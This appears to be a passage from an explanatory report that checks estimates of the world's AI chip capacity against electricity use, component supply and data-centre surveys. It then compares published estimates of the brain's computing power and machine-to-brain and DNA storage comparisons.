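### A ceiling from electricity

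The same reasoning also works in reverse, from power to computing capacity. Epoch AI used it to convert OpenAI's disclosed power capacity into about 1.7 million H100e. For the whole world, it gives an upper limit on how much computing is possible.

The limit depends on the efficiency of the best hardware. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, has an estimated 1.02 million H100e and 824 megawatts of power for its computing equipment. Cooling and other losses add an average of 30 percent at the 99 sites that Epoch AI covers, and including them gives about 1.05 kilowatts per H100e. The IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate as power systems adjust* gives the figure for world electricity consumption.

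| Electricity used in 2025 | Average power | Most H100e it could run | 8-bit operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole world, 28,600 TWh | 3,265 GW | 3.1 billion | 6 × 10^24 |
| All data centres, 485 TWh | 55 GW | 53 million | 1 × 10^23 |
| AI-focused data centres, about 155 TWh | 18 GW | 17 million | 3 × 10^22 |

If installation took three months, AI chips in operation rose from about 5 million to 16 million H100e during 2025 and averaged around 9 million. That average is below all three limits, and it would have to be almost six times higher to exceed the limit for all data centres.

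These limits apply to computers running at the same time, so installed capacity can exceed them. Even allowing for idle time, the method rules out Naik's upper figure of 10^24 FLOP/s for 2014. An H100 performs 67 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second on 700 watts, so reaching 10^24 FLOP/s with H100s would take more than 10,000 GW, over three times the world's average electricity use in 2025. If the H100s ran only 8 percent of the time, they would still use a quarter of the world's electricity, and 2014 hardware was much less efficient. Unlike Grace's objection to the same figure, this argument doesn't depend on hardware prices.

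### The manufacturing check

Epoch AI also compares its chip counts with the supply of three components. The first is advanced silicon wafers, which come mostly from TSMC. The second is capacity in CoWoS, the TSMC process that joins processors and memory into one package. The third is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of fast DRAM beside the processor. For packaging, the calculation is

wafers needed = chips ÷ (packages per wafer × share that pass testing)

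Epoch AI estimates the supply separately. For packaging, it assumes monthly capacity rose in a straight line between analysts' year-end figures, from about 37,500 wafers in 2024 to 70,000 in 2025, which gives roughly 645,000 wafers for 2025. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD needed about 87 percent of that total. They also took about 90 percent of the world's HBM, by value, but only about 10 percent of TSMC's advanced wafers.

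The packaging and HBM figures put a fairly tight upper limit on the chip count. Making 11 percent more chips in 2025 would have taken the four companies all the HBM, and making 15 percent more would have taken all the packaging capacity. The wafer figure provides no useful limit. These percentages also depend on estimates of how much packaging and HBM each chip needs.

Evidence that the count isn't far too high is weaker, because the model assigns any unexplained supply to "other" buyers. Still, SK Hynix and Micron, which make HBM, had sold out for 2025, so a large unexplained surplus would be suspicious. There was such a surplus in the last quarter of 2024, when the model assigned more than a third of the HBM, worth about $2.65 billion, to other buyers. SemiAnalysis had estimated that Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks to China that December, just before American export controls took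 effect. At 16 gigabytes a stack and $12 to $15 a gigabyte, those stacks were worth $1.3 to $1.7 billion, or at least half of the surplus.

Outside analysts mostly agree with the results:

| Quantity | Epoch AI | Outside estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's packaging wafers, 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 (JP Morgan) |
| AMD's packaging wafers, 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 (JP Morgan) |
| Google's packaging wafers, 2025 | 81,000 | 80,000 (Global Semi Research), 96,000 (JP Morgan) |
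| Google's packaging wafers, 2024 | 51,000 | 70,000 (JP Morgan) |
| Nvidia's share of HBM, 2025 | 69% | 68% (TrendForce) |
| Amazon's share of HBM, 2025 | 6% | 8% (TrendForce) |

The largest gap is for Google in 2024, possibly because JP Morgan counts everything made through Broadcom, including chips for Meta.

The figures in this comparison are less independent than they look. The chip numbers come from Epoch AI's own sales data, and Epoch AI's *FAQ* warns that any error in that data carries through to the component estimates. Some analysts also supply data for both the model and the check. SemiWiki, for example, provides packaging capacity figures used in the model and market shares used to check it. JP Morgan's wafer counts are better evidence, although the bank doesn't publish its method.

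The manufacturing data also include unsold chips, which a sales count misses. Reuters reported that Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025. Export controls had also forced Nvidia to write off $1.9 billion of H20s. Epoch AI divides that amount by its estimate of what each chip cost to make and gets 600,000 to 700,000 chips. Separate reports gave the same number, which supports the cost estimate. Together, the unsold H200s and written-off H20s come to about 0.8 million H100e, or 4 percent of the total sold.

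### Counting the data centres

Satellite images provide a check that doesn't start from sales. Epoch AI looks for large buildings with cooling equipment, backup generators and an electrical substation, and estimates each site's power from the cooling equipment:

computing power supply = number of cooling units × capacity of each ÷ overhead

At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch's model estimated the towers' cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts.

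The method can also produce large errors. Epoch AI first mistook the condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. It now expects 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Where another estimate was available, the cooling model's result was 77 to 118 percent of it, but Epoch AI had adjusted the model using some of the same data.

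Epoch AI estimates that the sites it had found by 31 March 2026 held 5.2 million H100e in operation, or 26 percent of the 20.2 million sold through 2025. Coverage reached 44 percent across 86 sites by September and 46 percent on 3 December, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. Because world capacity was also growing, the capacity in the database must have more than doubled between March and September. It is easy to count a site twice in any inventory, and a published version of the data included a test entry that duplicated the Omaha site. Counting it would have added only about 1 percent in March.

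Partial coverage can confirm a minimum. If the site estimates are right, 26 percent coverage means the sales total is at most 3.8 times the true figure, and 46 percent coverage lowers that limit to 2.2 times. Partial coverage can't show that the remaining chips exist or rule out many more. Epoch AI looks for the largest sites first, so its sites aren't a random sample and can't simply be scaled up to a total. It may miss many data centres below 100 megawatts, and some Amazon buildings have no visible cooling equipment.

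This check is only partly independent of sales data. The power estimates come from images, permits and company statements. But to convert power into H100e, Epoch AI usually infers the chip type from its data on which companies own which chips. The coverage percentage also uses the sales total as its denominator. A comparison in gigawatts is therefore more independent of sales data than one in H100e.

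### Combining the errors

Suppose an estimate multiplies three independent inputs that could be off by factors of 1.5, 2 and 3. Multiplying these factors gives 9, but that would require all three errors to be at their limits and in the same direction. The usual method is to add the squares of the logarithms and take the square root:

√(0.176² + 0.301² + 0.477²) = 0.591, and 10^0.591 = 3.9

The combined error is a factor of about 3.9. All three factors must refer to the same level of confidence, such as 90 percent. The largest factor contributes most, so eliminating the factor of 1.5 would only reduce the combined error to 3.7, while cutting the factor of 3 to 1.5 would reduce it to 2.5.

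In the electricity check, the overhead is uncertain by a factor of 1.12 around its midpoint and the average draw by a factor of 1.15. With a factor of 1.5 for the chip count, the combined error is a factor of 1.56. The estimate is about 100 TWh, with a range of 64 to 156 TWh, which just includes the IEA's implied figure of 155 TWh.

Errors that share a cause, such as a chip price that is too high in every quarter, don't cancel in this way. For the AI chip total, suppose the Nvidia count could be off by 20 percent, a little more than the 15 percent gap for Blackwell, and each of the other four companies' counts by 50 percent. Weighted by each company's share of capacity, these errors combine to 16 percent of the total if they are independent and 30 percent if they are all in the same direction, so a factor of 1.3 is a cautious allowance.

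Growth rates can be much less certain than the levels they are calculated from. Epoch AI estimated that the capacity of the largest AI data centre was growing 3.3-fold a year. It then ran 1,000 simulations with random errors in the capacities and dates, and the middle 90 percent of growth rates fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold.

Such calculations do not account for a wrong definition or a missing class of device. Including embedded chips, for example, raised Hilbert and López's total for 2007 by a factor of 30. A useful statement of the AI chip total therefore gives its scope as well as its range. Chips sold by the five largest designers by the end of 2025 had a combined peak 8-bit rate equal to that of 15 to 26 million H100s. This total excludes smaller designers, phones, personal computers and ordinary servers.

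The factors in the table are judgements based on revisions, competing estimates and how sensitive each total is to its inputs. They apply within each total's stated scope.

| Total | Likely error, either way | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips sold, 2025 | Factor of 1.3 | Audited revenue covers most of it, but prices and the mix of models are estimates |
| Storage capacity, 2025 | 1.3 | Shipment data are in bytes, but device lifetimes are uncertain |
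| Transistors made, in 2025 or ever | 1.5 | The number of bits per flash cell is uncertain, and shipment figures conflict |
| World AI capacity scaled up from known sites, 2026 | 1.7 | More than half of the capacity has no known location |
| General-purpose computers, 2007 | 2 | Device counts are good, but one old test program sets the speeds |
| Graphics chips and TPUs, from spending, 2023 | 3 | Spending data, prices and lifetimes are all uncertain |
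| All computers including embedded chips, 2007 | 3 to 5 | Graphics chips dominate, and their speeds need a rough conversion |
| All computing devices today | 10 or more | Nobody has repeated the 2007 inventory |
| Data created in a year | Unknown | The definition changes, and no measured total exists |

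## Estimating how many operations a brain performs

A neuron, or nerve cell, receives signals from other neurons through its dendrites, a tree of fine branches. If these signals push its voltage past a threshold, it fires, sending an electrical impulse along its output fibre, the axon. The axon also branches, and its ends meet other neurons at synapses. An impulse that reaches a synapse can release a chemical that raises or lowers the next neuron's voltage. The size of this effect is the synapse's weight, and the brain learns partly by changing these weights.

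Brains have no specification sheet, so the usual estimate multiplies three numbers:

FLOP/s = synapses × impulses per second at each synapse × FLOPs per synaptic operation

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) reviewed the evidence for each number. He consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy, a grant maker that wanted to know when AI might match human abilities.

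| Factor | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10^14 | 10^15 |
| Impulses per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOPs per synaptic operation | 1 | 100 |
| Product (FLOP/s) | 10^13 | 10^17 |

The extremes of the result assume that all three factors are at the low ends of their ranges or all at the high ends. If the factors were independent, the rule for combining errors would give a range of 6 × 10^13 to 1.7 × 10^16, a factor of 17 either side of 10^15. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10 percent.

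### Synapses and firing rates

The number of neurons is fairly well known. A 2009 count found 86 billion in the adult male brain, give or take 8 billion. Synapses are harder to count because they are only 200 to 500 nanometres across, which is too small to see without an electron microscope, and they start to decay soon after death. Textbook estimates are 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, or 10^14 to 10^15 in all. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* uses a narrower range of 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 for the total.

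Firing rates have caused larger errors. A neuron can fire more than 100 times a second, and several early estimates used a rate of that order as the average. In 1999, for example, Ray Kurzweil multiplied 10^14 connections by 200 calculations a second each and got 2 × 10^16 calculations a second. At one impulse per second, the same method gives 10^14.

The brain's energy supply makes such high averages very unlikely. During an impulse, charged atoms flow through the cell's membrane, and the cell uses energy to pump them back. Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the human cortex, the brain's outer layer, fire 0.16 times a second on average. When he chose inputs that all lowered the estimated energy per impulse, the figure rose only to 0.94. An average of 1.8 would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and 13 would take more than the whole body uses.

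Recordings in living brains show neurons firing between 0.01 and 10 times a second. These rates are probably biased upwards because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90 percent of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly ever fire.

Lennie's calculation leaves out the cerebellum, which contains about 80 percent of the brain's neurons. Most of those neurons have relatively few synapses, so their firing rate affects the total less than you might expect from their number. Some of Carlsmith's experts used averages as high as 10 impulses a second. That would raise the top of Carlsmith's range to 10^18, but only if Lennie was wrong by a factor of 10 to 100.

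### FLOPs per synaptic operation

In the simplest model, an impulse adds the synapse's weight to the next neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP. No multiplication is needed, because an impulse either arrives or doesn't. The weight doesn't need high precision. One study found that synapses store at least 4.7 bits each, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit arithmetic would be enough, which is the precision used to define the H100-equivalent.

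His upper figure of 100 FLOPs covers a more detailed model by Sarpeshkar, who allows 40 FLOPs to model how each impulse's effect builds up and fades over 20 milliseconds. It also leaves room for learning, for which several experts favoured allowing 1 to 100 FLOPs per impulse.

All these figures assume that a computer updates a synapse only when an impulse arrives. Some simulations update every synapse every millisecond. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, that takes 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update.

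Working out when each neuron fires adds a similar amount. There are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but a computer may have to update each neuron every millisecond. Eugene Izhikevich's model takes 13 FLOPs to simulate one neuron for a millisecond, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which represents the flow of charged atoms, takes 1,200 FLOPs, or about 10^17 FLOP/s in total. Izhikevich compared the two and got his own model to reproduce 21 features of real neurons' firing but the Hodgkin-Huxley model only 19, so more arithmetic doesn't guarantee more realistic behaviour.

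### Merkle's energy limit

Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, began with a simple count, multiplying 10^15 synapses by 10 impulses a second to get 10^16 synaptic operations per second. He then calculated how many the brain could afford:

1. The brain uses about 25 watts, of which he allowed 10 for useful signalling.
2. In a fibre with an insulating sheath, an impulse jumps between gaps about a millimetre apart. Each jump discharges the membrane, which stores energy like a capacitor: ½ × (9 × 10^-13 farads) × (0.11 volts)² = 5 × 10^-15 joules.
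3. Ten watts can therefore power at most 2 × 10^15 jumps a second.
4. People can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds, enough time for a signal to cross 100 synapses while travelling about 100 millimetres. That makes one synapse per millimetre, so the limit is also 2 × 10^15 synaptic operations per second.

The last step is the weakest. It counts only the synapses that a signal crosses one after another, but a single axon also forms many synapses side by side along its branches. With more synapses per millimetre, the same energy would support more synaptic operations. But fibres without a sheath use more energy per millimetre, which would lower the limit.

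### Scaling up from the retina

Another approach is to take a piece of nervous tissue whose job is well understood, work out how much computing the same job needs, and multiply by the size of the brain. The usual choice is the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Each of its million output fibres reports edges or movement in one small patch of the image. Moravec (1998), in *Brains, Eyes and Computers*, estimated the cost from his experience with robot vision:

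10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10^9 instructions per second

He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave 10^14 instructions per second.

Merkle made almost the same calculation but assumed 100 updates a second, so his figure for the retina was ten times higher. He then compared the brain with the retina by number of nerve cells instead of size, which gave a ratio of only 100 to 10,000 and a total of 10^12 to 10^14.

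The total depends heavily on the multiplier. By Moravec's figures, the brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina (10^11 versus 10^8), and using that ratio as the multiplier would cut his total to 10^12. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalls making an earlier estimate, scaled by neuron count, that came to 10^13.

The amount of computation needed to do the retina's job is just as uncertain. Some recent neural networks that predict the impulses of individual retinal output cells need 10^7 FLOP/s or more per cell, compared with Moravec's 1,000 instructions per second. Using 10^7 with his multiplier gives 10^18 FLOP/s for the whole brain. But these networks reproduce the cell's pattern of impulses, while Moravec's programs only find edges and movement. He says his total is probably too low to simulate actual neurons, because it assumes efficient programs that do the work of groups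 of about a thousand neurons.

Eric Drexler extended this approach to other abilities by comparing AI systems for tasks such as image recognition and translation with the brain's performance. He concluded that 10^15 FLOP/s exceeds the brain's basic capacity, according to AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*.

### Simulating the brain in more detail

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a 2008 roadmap for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated how much computation it would take to copy a particular brain at several levels of detail. For each row of their table, they multiplied the number of parts by the FLOPs per part and the number of time steps per second.

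| What the computer simulates | Calculation | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^13 × 1 × 10^2 | 10^15 |
| Impulses of individual neurons | 10^15 × 10 × 10^3 | 10^18 as published |
| Voltages in each part of a neuron | 10^15 × 10^3 × 10^4 | 10^22 |
| Concentrations of small molecules | 10^18 × 10^3 × 10^4 | 10^25 |
| Concentrations of proteins as well | 10^19 × 10^3 × 10^4 | 10^26 |
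| Movements of single molecules | 10^25 × 10^3 × 10^15 | 10^43 |

The numbers in the second row actually multiply to 10^19, an inconsistency that Carlsmith also noticed. The third row has a similar problem, because the original table gives 1,000 FLOPs per millisecond, not per time step, and at that rate the total would be 10^21.

Participants at a 2007 workshop on brain emulation mostly expected that it would require a level of detail somewhere between individual impulses and small molecules, which leaves a range of 10^18 to 10^25. In a later model from the Future of Humanity Institute, the level is drawn at random from a distribution centred near the voltage level. Moving one level up or down from that centre changes the estimate by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000.

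Two early simulations that Sandberg and Bostrom describe show the same effect in practice. In 2005 Izhikevich simulated 10^11 simple neurons with 10^15 synapses on 27 processors, each running at 3 billion cycles per second. Simulating one second of brain activity took 50 days, or about 3.5 × 10^17 processor cycles. A 2006 simulation on an IBM supercomputer used the Hodgkin-Huxley model and divided each neuron into six parts. It had only 11 billion synapses, but one second of activity took 5,942 seconds at a nominal 11.5 trillion FLOP/s, which is 6 million FLOPs per synapse. At that rate a whole brain would need 6 × 10^20 to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs, though part of the difference between the two simulations is overhead.

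The brain can't perform as many operations as the highest figures in the table, at least if it works like an ordinary computer. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. On 20 watts, the brain could erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits a second. (Sandberg published a limit of 1.6 × 10^22 in 2016, but he used 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, which is too low.) Operations that erase nothing aren't subject to this limit, so Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive. Still, the 10^43 FLOP/s for single molecules is best understood as the computing power needed to simulate the brain's chemistry, most of which may have nothing to do with thinking.

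### Why the published range is so wide

AI Impacts once reported that published estimates of the brain's computing ranged from 3 × 10^13 to 10^25 FLOP/s, with a median of 10^18. It used that median to express the world's hardware as a number of brains. Its newer page gives a range of 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. The median doesn't mean much, because the estimates measure different things. Moravec and Drexler estimated how much computing would match the brain's performance, Merkle counted its signals, and the highest estimates include the molecules inside its cells.

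Some of the spread comes from errors and conversions. The 10^28 figure is probably Sandberg and Bostrom's listing of Tuszynski's estimate, which is based on protein tubes inside cells. Carlsmith gives 10^21 for the same work. The two sources also differ by a factor of 100 on Thagard's estimate, which counts proteins.

At the low end, Sandberg and Bostrom list 2 × 10^12 synaptic operations per second for Seitz. The inputs they give are at least 50 billion neurons, 20,000 shared synapses per neuron and 40 impulses a second. If each synapse is shared by two neurons, the product is 2 × 10^16, so the published exponent is probably a misprint. Freitas got only about 10^12 FLOP/s because he started with 10^14 one-bit signals a second and divided by 64 to express them as 64-bit numbers.

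### Measuring communication instead

AI Impacts suspects that communication limits the brain more than arithmetic does. It estimates that the brain uses at least 10 percent of its energy to send signals, and that axons and other wiring make up a substantial part of its mass. Brains would probably have evolved with less wiring if faster communication weren't valuable. Communication is often the bottleneck in large computers too.

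It therefore measures the brain in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a unit from a supercomputer test called Graph 500. The test measures how fast a computer can explore a huge random network, and an edge is a link between two points in that network. In the brain, the links are synapses:

1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 impulses per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

This estimate leaves out the number of FLOPs per synaptic operation, the least certain factor in the usual estimate. In November 2014, the fastest machine on the Graph 500 list, the American supercomputer Sequoia, reached 0.24 × 10^14 TEPS, slightly above the bottom of the brain's range.

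The comparison is approximate. Each point in the test network has about 32 links, while a neuron has 3,600 to 6,400 by AI Impacts' count, which includes inputs and outputs. AI Impacts expects the difference in links per point to matter little, because the work depends mainly on how many links the computer follows. An impulse's exact timing might also carry information, but finer timing would raise the estimate slowly, because doubling the number of possible times adds only one bit to the message.

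AI Impacts also converted TEPS into FLOP/s. Eight supercomputers averaged 1.7 billion TEPS for every trillion FLOP/s, with a median of 1.9 billion. Using the median, the estimate for the brain is 0.9 × 10^16 to 34 × 10^16 FLOP/s. This conversion assigns more than 500 FLOPs to every synaptic operation because supercomputers have that much arithmetic capacity for each edge they can follow, so it doesn't measure how much arithmetic a brain needs.

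### Dendrites and slower signals

The usual estimate treats a neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs. Real dendrites can also produce their own impulses and combine nearby inputs in complicated ways. In one set of measurements, dendrites fired 5 to 10 times as often as the cell body.

Separate calculations in a neuron's branches don't necessarily add much arithmetic. In an example of Carlsmith's, a neuron has 1,000 inputs. Adding them up takes 1,000 FLOPs, and calculating whether the neuron fires takes 10 more. If the inputs are divided among ten branches, each with its own 10-FLOP calculation, the total rises from 1,010 to only 1,120 FLOPs.

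The example assumes that the computer processes every input at every step. But if each synapse receives one impulse per second, a neuron with 1,000 synapses receives only about one impulse per millisecond. If the computer also has to update 100 branches every millisecond, the number of operations can rise a hundredfold or more.

The best evidence for a much higher estimate is a 2020 study by Beniaguev and colleagues. They trained an artificial neural network to predict, millisecond by millisecond, the output of a detailed computer model of one cortical neuron. The network needed seven layers and about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, which comes to 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons. Dettmers (2015) had reached a similar figure, 1.1 × 10^21, by counting possible computations in dendrites and other parts of the neuron.

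The 2020 result probably overstates what a neuron contributes to thinking. Most of the difficulty came from one type of receptor, and without it a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. The researchers thought a smaller network might also work for the full neuron. Predicting a system can also take far more computing than the system could do. For example, forecasters need supercomputers to predict hurricanes, which couldn't do the same computing. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed a better test, teaching a real neuron to recognise handwritten digits. If a neuron could learn to do this, Carlsmith says, it would be very strong evidence that the simple models are inadequate.

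Slower chemical signals are less likely to change the total. Neurons release molecules called neuropeptides, which drift through the brain and affect whole groups of cells. By one estimate, a nerve ending releases one packet of them for about every 400 impulses. Glia, the brain's other main type of cell, also respond to signals and influence synapses. There are about as many glia as neurons, so they would less than double the total if each needed the same arithmetic as a neuron. A non-neuronal cell uses only about 3 percent as much energy as a neuron, which suggests that glia do less computation.

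Direct electrical connections between neurons are a possible exception, because they are fast and may need updating every millisecond. If so, they would have to be about 1,000 times rarer than ordinary synapses to avoid dominating the operation count. They are known to be rarer, but Carlsmith found no count precise enough to show whether they are that rare.

### Whether FLOPs are the right measure

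A synaptic operation isn't a FLOP, and nobody has shown that the brain does anything like floating-point arithmetic. Carlsmith argues that his estimate doesn't require it to. He compares the problem to replacing a steel bridge with a brick one. No number of bricks is "equivalent" to the steel, but an engineer can work out how many would be enough. Similarly, 10^15 FLOP/s may be enough to do what a brain does, even though the figure doesn't measure anything inside it.

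Counting a system's parts can badly overestimate the computation needed to match it. For example, Nvidia's V100 chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles a second. Someone who didn't know how it worked might allow one FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching it takes 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. The chip performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate would be 200,000 times too high. Counting synapses could lead to the same mistake, particularly if groups of neurons repeat the same signal to overcome noise. In one study, about ten variables were enough to describe the activity of local networks of thousands of neurons.

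An estimate can also be too low if its simple model of a neuron leaves out something essential. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Even at the 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron from the 2020 study, simulating them all would take about 6 × 10^12 FLOP/s, less than a tenth of an H100's ordinary 32-bit rate. Yet when Carlsmith wrote, no simulated worm behaved like a real one across a wide range of situations. Researchers lacked knowledge of how the neurons behave, which more computing power can't supply.

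## Comparing the world's machines with brains and other living things

Dividing a machine total by an estimate for one brain gives a number of "brain-equivalents". Both figures have to measure the same kind of event, but in the published comparisons they often don't.

### The 64 brains of 2007

The best-known comparison is in Hilbert and López's 2011 article. They wrote that the world's general-purpose computers, at 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second, were "in the same ballpark area" as the maximum number of nerve impulses in one human brain, 10^17 per second. The first number is 64 times the second, and Hilbert has also described the computers as equal to a group of 64 people. Including the embedded chips in their inventory would raise the group to 1,960 people.

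A note to the article, which Leitl (2011) copied into a mailing-list post, *IBM's Watson on Jeopardy tonight*, gives the source of the 10^17:

10^11 neurons × 1,000 connections × 1,000 impulses per second = 10^17

This figure counts impulses arriving at synapses and assumes that every neuron fires 1,000 times a second. At that rate, the brain's neurons would fire a total of only 10^14 times a second. A single neuron can fire at most 1,000 times a second, and the brain's energy supply limits the average to about 0.1 to 1.

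| Average firing rate | Synaptic operations per second in one brain | Brains equal to 6.4 × 10^18 instructions per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (published maximum) | 10^17 | 64 |
| 1 | 10^14 | 64,000 |
| 0.1 | 10^13 | 640,000 |

The computer total is a peak rate, but typical use is a better basis for comparison because a computer can run at its peak all day, while a brain can't sustain anything close to its maximum. People used at most 0.4 to 0.6 × 10^18 instructions per second in 2007, which equals the rate of 4,000 to 6,000 brains at one impulse per second. All these figures still treat an instruction and a synaptic operation as the same amount of work.

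The word "maximum" is missing from USC's press release, *How Much Information Is There in the World?* (2011), and from Hilbert's interview with Scientific American. In the interview, though, he added that he wasn't saying a computer that performs that many instructions per second is as intelligent as a brain.

### Brain-equivalents today

AI Impacts estimated that the world's hardware had a capacity of 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s at the end of 2015. Dividing this by 10^18 FLOP/s, its median published figure for a brain, gave 200 to 1,500 extra human minds. Using the lowest published figure, 3 × 10^13, raised the upper end to 50 million minds. Using the highest, 10^25, would have reduced the lower end to 0.00002 of a mind. The hardware estimate varies by a factor of 7.5, while the brain estimate varies by a factor of more than 300 billion.

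Carlsmith's figures for the brain, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, give a narrower range. The AI chips sold by the end of 2025, about 20 million H100e, have a combined 16-bit peak of 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. The table also shows a low and a high measure of the same hardware. The low measure uses the smaller of Epoch AI's two estimates of the chips already running, 12 million H100e, and assumes they reach 40 percent of their peak.

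| FLOP/s per brain | 12 million H100e at 40% of 16-bit peak | 20 million H100e at 16-bit peak | 20 million H100e at 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 480 million | 2 billion | 4 billion |
| 10^15 | 4.8 million | 20 million | 40 million |
| 10^17 | 48,000 | 200,000 | 400,000 |

The answer varies about eightfold with the hardware measure and 10,000-fold with the brain estimate, so even a perfect count of the world's chips would remove little of the uncertainty. Including phones and personal computers might double the totals, and so would using the rough figure of 40 million H100e for September 2026.

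An H100's 16-bit peak is almost exactly 10^15 FLOP/s, so at the middle estimate each H100e counts as one brain. On that basis OpenAI had about 100,000 brain-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

Comparing memory gives a very different result. At one byte per synapse, storing a brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would take 100 to 1,000 terabytes. An H100 has only 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so one brain would need 1,250 to 12,500 of the chips, and 20 million H100s could hold only 1,600 to 16,000 brains. Either measure is a reasonable choice, but their results differ by a factor of more than 1,000.

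### Transistors, neurons and synapses

Counting parts avoids FLOP/s altogether. Handy's total of 1.3 × 10^22 transistors made by April 2018 is far more than the number of synapses in one brain. But 8 billion people have 8 × 10^23 to 8 × 10^24 synapses, or 60 to 600 times as many as his transistors. Pairing transistors with neurons reverses the result. Humanity has about 7 × 10^20 neurons, so the transistors outnumber them 19 to 1. (With the lower count of about 3 sextillion transistors for 2018, it would be 4 to 1.)

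Transistors compare poorly with parts of the brain because most transistors are flash memory cells. A flash cell can hold nearly as many bits as a synapse, but a synapse also acts on every impulse that reaches it, while a flash cell does nothing until a processor reads its data. Many flash cells are in drives that nobody is using.

The transistors in logic chips are fewer but much faster. Manufacturers had made perhaps 8 × 10^20 of them by the end of 2025, including those in memory on the same chips. The table compares these with the synapses of 8 billion people, using firing rates of 0.1 to 1 per second.

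| Basis of comparison | Logic transistors | Humanity's synapses | Machines ÷ people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parts | 8 × 10^20 | 8 × 10^23 to 8 × 10^24 | 1/10,000 to 1/1,000 |
| Events per second, if each transistor switches a billion times a second | 8 × 10^29 | 8 × 10^22 to 8 × 10^24 | 100,000 to 10 million |
| FLOP/s, at one FLOP per synaptic operation | 4 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^22 to 8 × 10^24 | 0.5 to 50 |

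The last row uses the efficiency of Nvidia's V100, which needs about 200,000 transistor-cycles for each FLOP. This greatly overestimates the machines' capacity, because many of these transistors are in scrapped devices, most of the others are idle at any moment, and few chips do as much arithmetic per transistor as a V100. Even so, the table shows how little we can learn from counting parts, since the same transistors can look like a ten-thousandth of humanity or ten million times as much.

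### Stored data and human DNA

DNA stores information as a sequence of chemical letters, called bases, which come in four types. Each letter takes two bits, so a byte can hold four. In *Digital and Biological Storage Systems*, Bilski puts one copy of the human genome at 3.1 billion letters, or 775 megabytes. About 2 percent of it, or 15 megabytes, codes for proteins.

In a 2011 article, Hilbert and López compared the world's stored data with the "roughly 10^23 bits" in the DNA of one adult. They multiplied 4 bits per base pair by 3 billion base pairs and 60 trillion cells in a note, which actually comes to 7.2 × 10^23 bits. The four bits count both strands of the DNA, although each letter on one strand determines its partner on the other. Hilbert and López corrected this to two bits in 2012, which halves the total to 45 zettabytes. They gave it as about 10^22 bytes and called the world's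 309 exabytes the same order of magnitude, but 45 zettabytes is nearly 150 times as much.

The multiplication also assumes that every cell carries a genome. Red blood cells, which make up more than 80 percent of the body's cells, have no nucleus or genome. Later counts put the total at about 30 trillion cells, so perhaps 3 to 5 trillion contain a full set of DNA. Each of these has two copies of the genome, one from each parent, so together they hold 5 to 8 zettabytes.

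| DNA counted | Bytes | World storage at the end of 2025 (about 11 zettabytes) as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| One copy of the genome | 7.75 × 10^8 | 14 trillion |
| One adult, 2011 calculation | 9 × 10^22 | 0.1 |
| One adult, 2012 calculation | 4.5 × 10^22 | 0.2 |
| One adult, only cells with a nucleus | 5 to 8 × 10^21 | 1.4 to 2.2 |
| Both copies for each of 7.2 billion people | 1.1 × 10^19 | 1,000 |

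Published comparisons of the world's stored data in 2007 with the information in one person's DNA disagree. In a single interview, Hilbert said that the data amounted to about a third of the information in the DNA and then that the DNA could store 300 times more. USC put the share at less than one percent. The original calculation divided 295 exabytes of data by 90 zettabytes for the DNA, which gives 0.33 percent. This is consistent with both "300 times more" and "less than one percent", so "one third" was probably meant to be one third of one percent.

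The larger problem is that an adult's cells contain trillions of nearly identical copies of the same DNA. The compression program in Hilbert and López's thought experiment would reduce a person's DNA to about a gigabyte, plus a list of the mutations that individual cells have picked up. Their storage total for machines also counts duplicates, but it seldom includes trillions of copies of the same file.

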